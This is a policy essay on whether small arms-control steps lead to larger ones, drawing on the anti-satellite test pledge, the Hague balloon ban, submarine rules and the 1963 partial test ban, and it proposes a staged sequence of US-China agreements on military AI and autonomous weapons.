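The cyber norms gained wider support in stages, but no body investigates whether states have broken them. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one against damaging another state's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, hackers whom the United States later linked to Russian military intelligence cut the power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers. In 2017 a new group of experts failed to agree on how international law applies to cyber operations. The UN General Assembly then opened talks to every member state, and in 2021 all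 of them endorsed the norms. In 2025 they agreed to make the talks permanent. This progress depended on leaving the norms voluntary.

The pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests began with a single government. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris. Five months later the United States promised not to conduct such tests. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025) explains that the United States gave up little, because its forces depend on satellites, debris threatens every country's satellites, and these missiles have limited military use. The pledge still allows tests that destroy nothing, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out, and it permits developing the missiles and even using them in war.

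Other countries can also verify the US commitment not to conduct destructive anti-satellite (ASAT) missile tests, which is not true of most proposals on military AI. An exploding satellite leaves debris that they can track. The US State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", in tweets quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

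In December 2022 the General Assembly backed the pledge by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions, but far fewer governments made it themselves. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, counted 37 in October 2023. Almost three years later there were 38, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*. China, India and Russia, the other three countries that have destroyed satellites this way, had not joined when Sooi wrote.

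Sooi interviewed officials from a few countries. Some blamed geopolitics, and some developing countries lacked the experts to judge what the pledge would commit them to. Officials also cited the pledge's narrowness as a reason to support or oppose it. Supporters saw it as a building block for a treaty, while opponents wanted a treaty first. Pakistan's delegate expressed the second view in October 2026, saying that voluntary measures can "neither substitute for legally binding obligations nor be made a precondition for them", according to Arab News' *Pakistan calls for legally binding treaty to prevent arms race*.

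The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* recommended a treaty against anti-satellite missile tests because they are relatively easy to define and attribute. That still looks like the natural next step. The pledge against these tests addressed a real danger, since 2,773 catalogued pieces of debris from anti-satellite tests are still in orbit (Secure World Foundation, *Global Counterspace Capabilities*, 2026). But the pledge covers only missiles fired from Earth, so a government can keep it and still prepare for war in space, and the competition has moved to other weapons. In September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States had weapons in orbit to defend its forces, without saying what they were (Stassis, *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*, 2026).

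### Balloons and submarines

In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, persuaded them to limit the ban to five years. Balloons could not yet be steered, so their bombs might land anywhere. But he thought later aircraft could be accurate enough to shorten wars and save lives. People now make much the same argument for autonomous weapons.

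The 1899 Hague ban on dropping bombs from balloons was easy to agree on because armies had no useful bombers and gave up almost nothing. By the time governments met again in 1907, airships and aeroplanes were flying, and the powers that expected to use them refused to renew the ban. Other states renewed it until the end of a third peace conference, which never took place, so it formally remains in force. In practice it collapsed once the technology worked, and an Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya in 1911.

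The rules on submarines seemed more successful until the war began. The 1930 rule required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship had resisted or refused to stop. In 1936 governments opened the rule to every state, and nearly 50 had accepted it by 1939, including Germany. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning. The submarine's captain was under orders to obey the rule and apparently mistook the liner for an armed ship. But Germany lifted most restrictions within months, and the United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping hours after Pearl Harbor.

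Governments had strengthened the submarine rule's legal status and more of them had joined it, but neither change could make the rule practical, because a submarine still had no room for a merchant crew and was easy to sink while it waited on the surface. Before seeking more signatures, sponsors of a rule that requires an operator to control a drone throughout its flight should settle what crews will do when jamming cuts the link.

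### Did the partial test ban help or delay the full one?

President Kennedy saw a test ban as a first step toward nuclear disarmament, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Advocates of small steps expect officials to get used to restraint, to learn that a rival keeps its word, and to build institutions that can take on more. The Helsinki agreement of 1975 is a fair example of an institution that took on more. As War on the Rocks notes, European states renegotiated its measures on military openness several times, most recently in the Vienna Document of 2011.

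The argument from trust is weaker when the first promise is easy to keep, because an unreliable rival would probably keep it too. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be reliable, and would keep even a demanding limit on drones, or opportunistic, and would break it. Suppose also that an opportunist has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an easy promise each year. After five years of visible compliance, the chance that the rival is reliable has risen only from 50 to 56 per cent, since 1 / (1 + 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.56. If the first promise were hard enough that an opportunist had only a 60 per cent chance of keeping it each year, the chance would rise to 93 per cent.

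In the joining model, a government needed to be 73 per cent confident before it limited its drones. Five years of an easy promise would not make it that confident. A promise that nobody can see being kept, such as one about software inside a nuclear command post, would build even less trust.

Sceptics think a partial deal can do harm by settling the part of a problem that frightens people and leaving the rest. The 1963 treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the open air, which had spread far more fallout than underground ones, and public concern dropped. The historian Paul Boyer cites polls in which 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent in 1964. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty made underground tests routine. The United States conducted about 300 tests up to the end of 1962, or 17 a year, and about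 680 from 1964 to 1992, or 24 a year. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, warned that permitting any tests would leave a loophole for new nuclear powers. India, a party to the treaty, did use that loophole in 1974, when it exploded its first nuclear device underground.

But the treaty was not solely to blame. Opinion may have changed because the Cuban missile crisis had passed, and the rate of testing before 1963 was low partly because of a moratorium that lasted almost three years. A full ban was also not available in 1963, because negotiators had tried for one and failed to agree on inspections.

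In April 1959 President Eisenhower offered to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere and to widen the ban later. The Soviet government refused and insisted on a ban on all tests. The testing moratorium collapsed in 1961, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in that year and the next, many of them in the open air. A partial ban in 1959 might have prevented much of the fallout from these tests, so it would have been worth having even if it had led to no further agreement.

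The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not lead quickly to a ban on all nuclear tests, partly because of the concessions its supporters made to get it approved. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated it in the Senate, approved it on conditions that included a continued programme of underground tests and better means of monitoring other countries. The continued tests guaranteed the weapons laboratories a future, while the monitoring condition helped to fund the science that later made a full ban easier to verify. Supporters of an agreement on military AI who have to win over opponents should offer money for verification research before offering to protect the programmes that a second agreement would limit.

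The treaty also allowed parties to propose amendments. In 1991 a group of them proposed turning it into a full ban, but any of the three original parties could veto an amendment, and the United States and Britain were opposed. The 1963 preamble had expressed the hope of ending all tests but set no date. In 1995 governments set a 1996 deadline for agreeing a full ban, and they met it. The end of the Cold War probably mattered more than the deadline, but a deadline at least makes it clear when a commitment is overdue.

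The 1963 ban stopped something the superpowers were doing. The existing nuclear pledges on AI are weaker in this respect, because they mostly rule out something nobody plans to do. They may reassure the public without reducing the danger much.

### Famous cases and software

Historians write more about small agreements that grew than about those that were forgotten. Suppose that 20 of 100 first agreements grew into something larger, and that historians wrote about 15 of these but only 8 of the other 80. A reader would find that 15 of the 23 agreements described, or about two-thirds, had grown, although only one in five of all first agreements did. Including the balloon and submarine cases reduces this bias only a little, because they are famous failures.

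Even when an agreement grew, the first step may not have been the cause, since governments that sign one agreement are often willing to sign another anyway. A first step may also be unnecessary. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had no smaller treaty on those missiles before it. Negotiations on the test ban and chemical weapons both advanced when the Cold War ended, a kind of change no diplomat can arrange. The record therefore shows that small steps sometimes come before large ones, but not how often they cause them.

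Some of these precedents are less useful for software. After 1963 the laboratories had to dig shafts to continue testing, which Burr and Montford describe as more expensive. A defence ministry that has promised not to let AI decide on attacks could, at almost no cost, call the AI's decision a recommendation and have an officer approve it with a quick click. A test explosion is also a single event that distant instruments can record, whereas a change to a drone's software may leave no trace outside the drone. States could ban the one main purpose of blinding lasers, but the software that finds a target for a missile may be similar to the software that finds a road for a car.

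The pace also differs from that of nuclear arms control. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained in Geneva that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. If the second step takes 22 years, as it did with nuclear tests, it may cover systems that no longer exist. But an army can restrict software faster than it can scrap missiles. If two governments agree to shorten the time a drone may search for targets, they can in principle change every drone at its next update.

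### A sequence for military AI

Working towards the hardest agreement in steps is better than attempting it directly only if the early steps improve its chances enough to offset the risk that they fail. Suppose a direct attempt to limit autonomous weapons has a 10 per cent chance of success. If a first step has an 80 per cent chance and a second then has a 60 per cent chance, both succeed 48 per cent of the time. The limit on autonomous weapons, as the third step, would then need a chance above about 21 per cent for the sequence to do better than the direct attempt, because 0.48 × 0.21 is about 0.10. The early steps therefore have to produce something that negotiators can use in the last one.

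| Step | What states agree on | Condition for moving on | Sign of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Humans decide, and a person checks every AI-generated attack warning against an independent source | China and the United States have told each other in writing whether their pledges cover warnings, the decision and the execution of orders | Two yearly meetings repeat the sentence of November 2024 without an answer |
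| Attacks on nuclear command systems | A designated senior official approves each target | Each side has named the office that approves, and a test message about a simulated intrusion has received an answer within an hour | No office has the authority, or alerts go unanswered |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Limits on targets, search time and area, with sealed records of each attack | In a joint exercise, the records match attacks that observers saw | Undefined phrases replace the limits, or exceptions cover most new weapons |

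The useful way to extend the launch pledge is to widen its scope. War on the Rocks reports that China, in its account of the September 2026 summit, affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". This is broader than the 2024 wording on nuclear weapons, but also vaguer. Under the proposed condition, each government would give three short answers and no technical details. If one government says that its pledge covers only the decision itself, that is still progress, because the other then knows where it has no assurance.

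More signatures can wait until the United States and China have agreed on a substantive text. Russia would be the most important addition. India says that nuclear disarmament should proceed step by step within a universal and non-discriminatory framework, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), so it may not want to endorse a finished American-Chinese text. It may be easier to persuade if it helps draft the agreement.

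Talks on attacks against nuclear command systems should begin before the launch pledge is complete, because each government can forbid its own software from attacking missile-warning satellites without first getting the other's answers about warnings. The condition in the table applies to the move towards limits on autonomous weapons, where being able to reach an official with authority over the system is more important for each side. The Incidents at Sea Agreement shows how valuable regular contact between such officials can be.

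If the negotiators can't agree on the definition of a nuclear command system, they could start with systems that serve only nuclear forces and add shared satellites later. This would leave out some of the most dangerous cases, so the text should set a date for returning to them. The two sides should also not secure agreement by adding a clause that permits everything the text doesn't mention. Such a clause would protect the activities the agreement leaves out, as the Joint Chiefs' demand for more tests did in 1963.

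Limits on autonomous weapons need the most preparation because they would take away something armies want. Two navies could begin with a rule that a named commander must approve each autonomous attack on the other's ships and aircraft. They could test sealed records in an exercise with targets visible to both sides. If observers count 40 attacks and the archive contains 36 records, the navies have found a problem before anyone's security depends on the records. They could publish the method but not the records, so that outside scientists could find the kind of mistakes that secrecy hid in 1958.

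The Geneva talks should run alongside the two navies' work. The president of November's review conference expects the talks to clarify which weapons existing law prohibits and which ones states could regulate instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. That division could supply the navies' list of permitted targets, and their exercises would show other governments whether the records work. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners called for a shorter timetable, with a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, and warned that discussions would continue to stall without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

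China and the United States should make their agreement legally binding only as the last step. They can revise a political commitment after each exercise, whereas an early treaty might lock in a bad definition, as the submarine rules did. The Geneva talks need not follow the same order, because states that already support binding rules have less reason to wait.

Each text should specify the date of the next review and the question participants must answer there, such as whether the rule for ships should also cover land forces. If two reviews in a row only reaffirm the existing commitment, the sponsors should announce that the step has stalled and move their diplomats to another one. They should keep the commitment in force, since it can still prevent accidents, but stop describing it as progress towards the next step.
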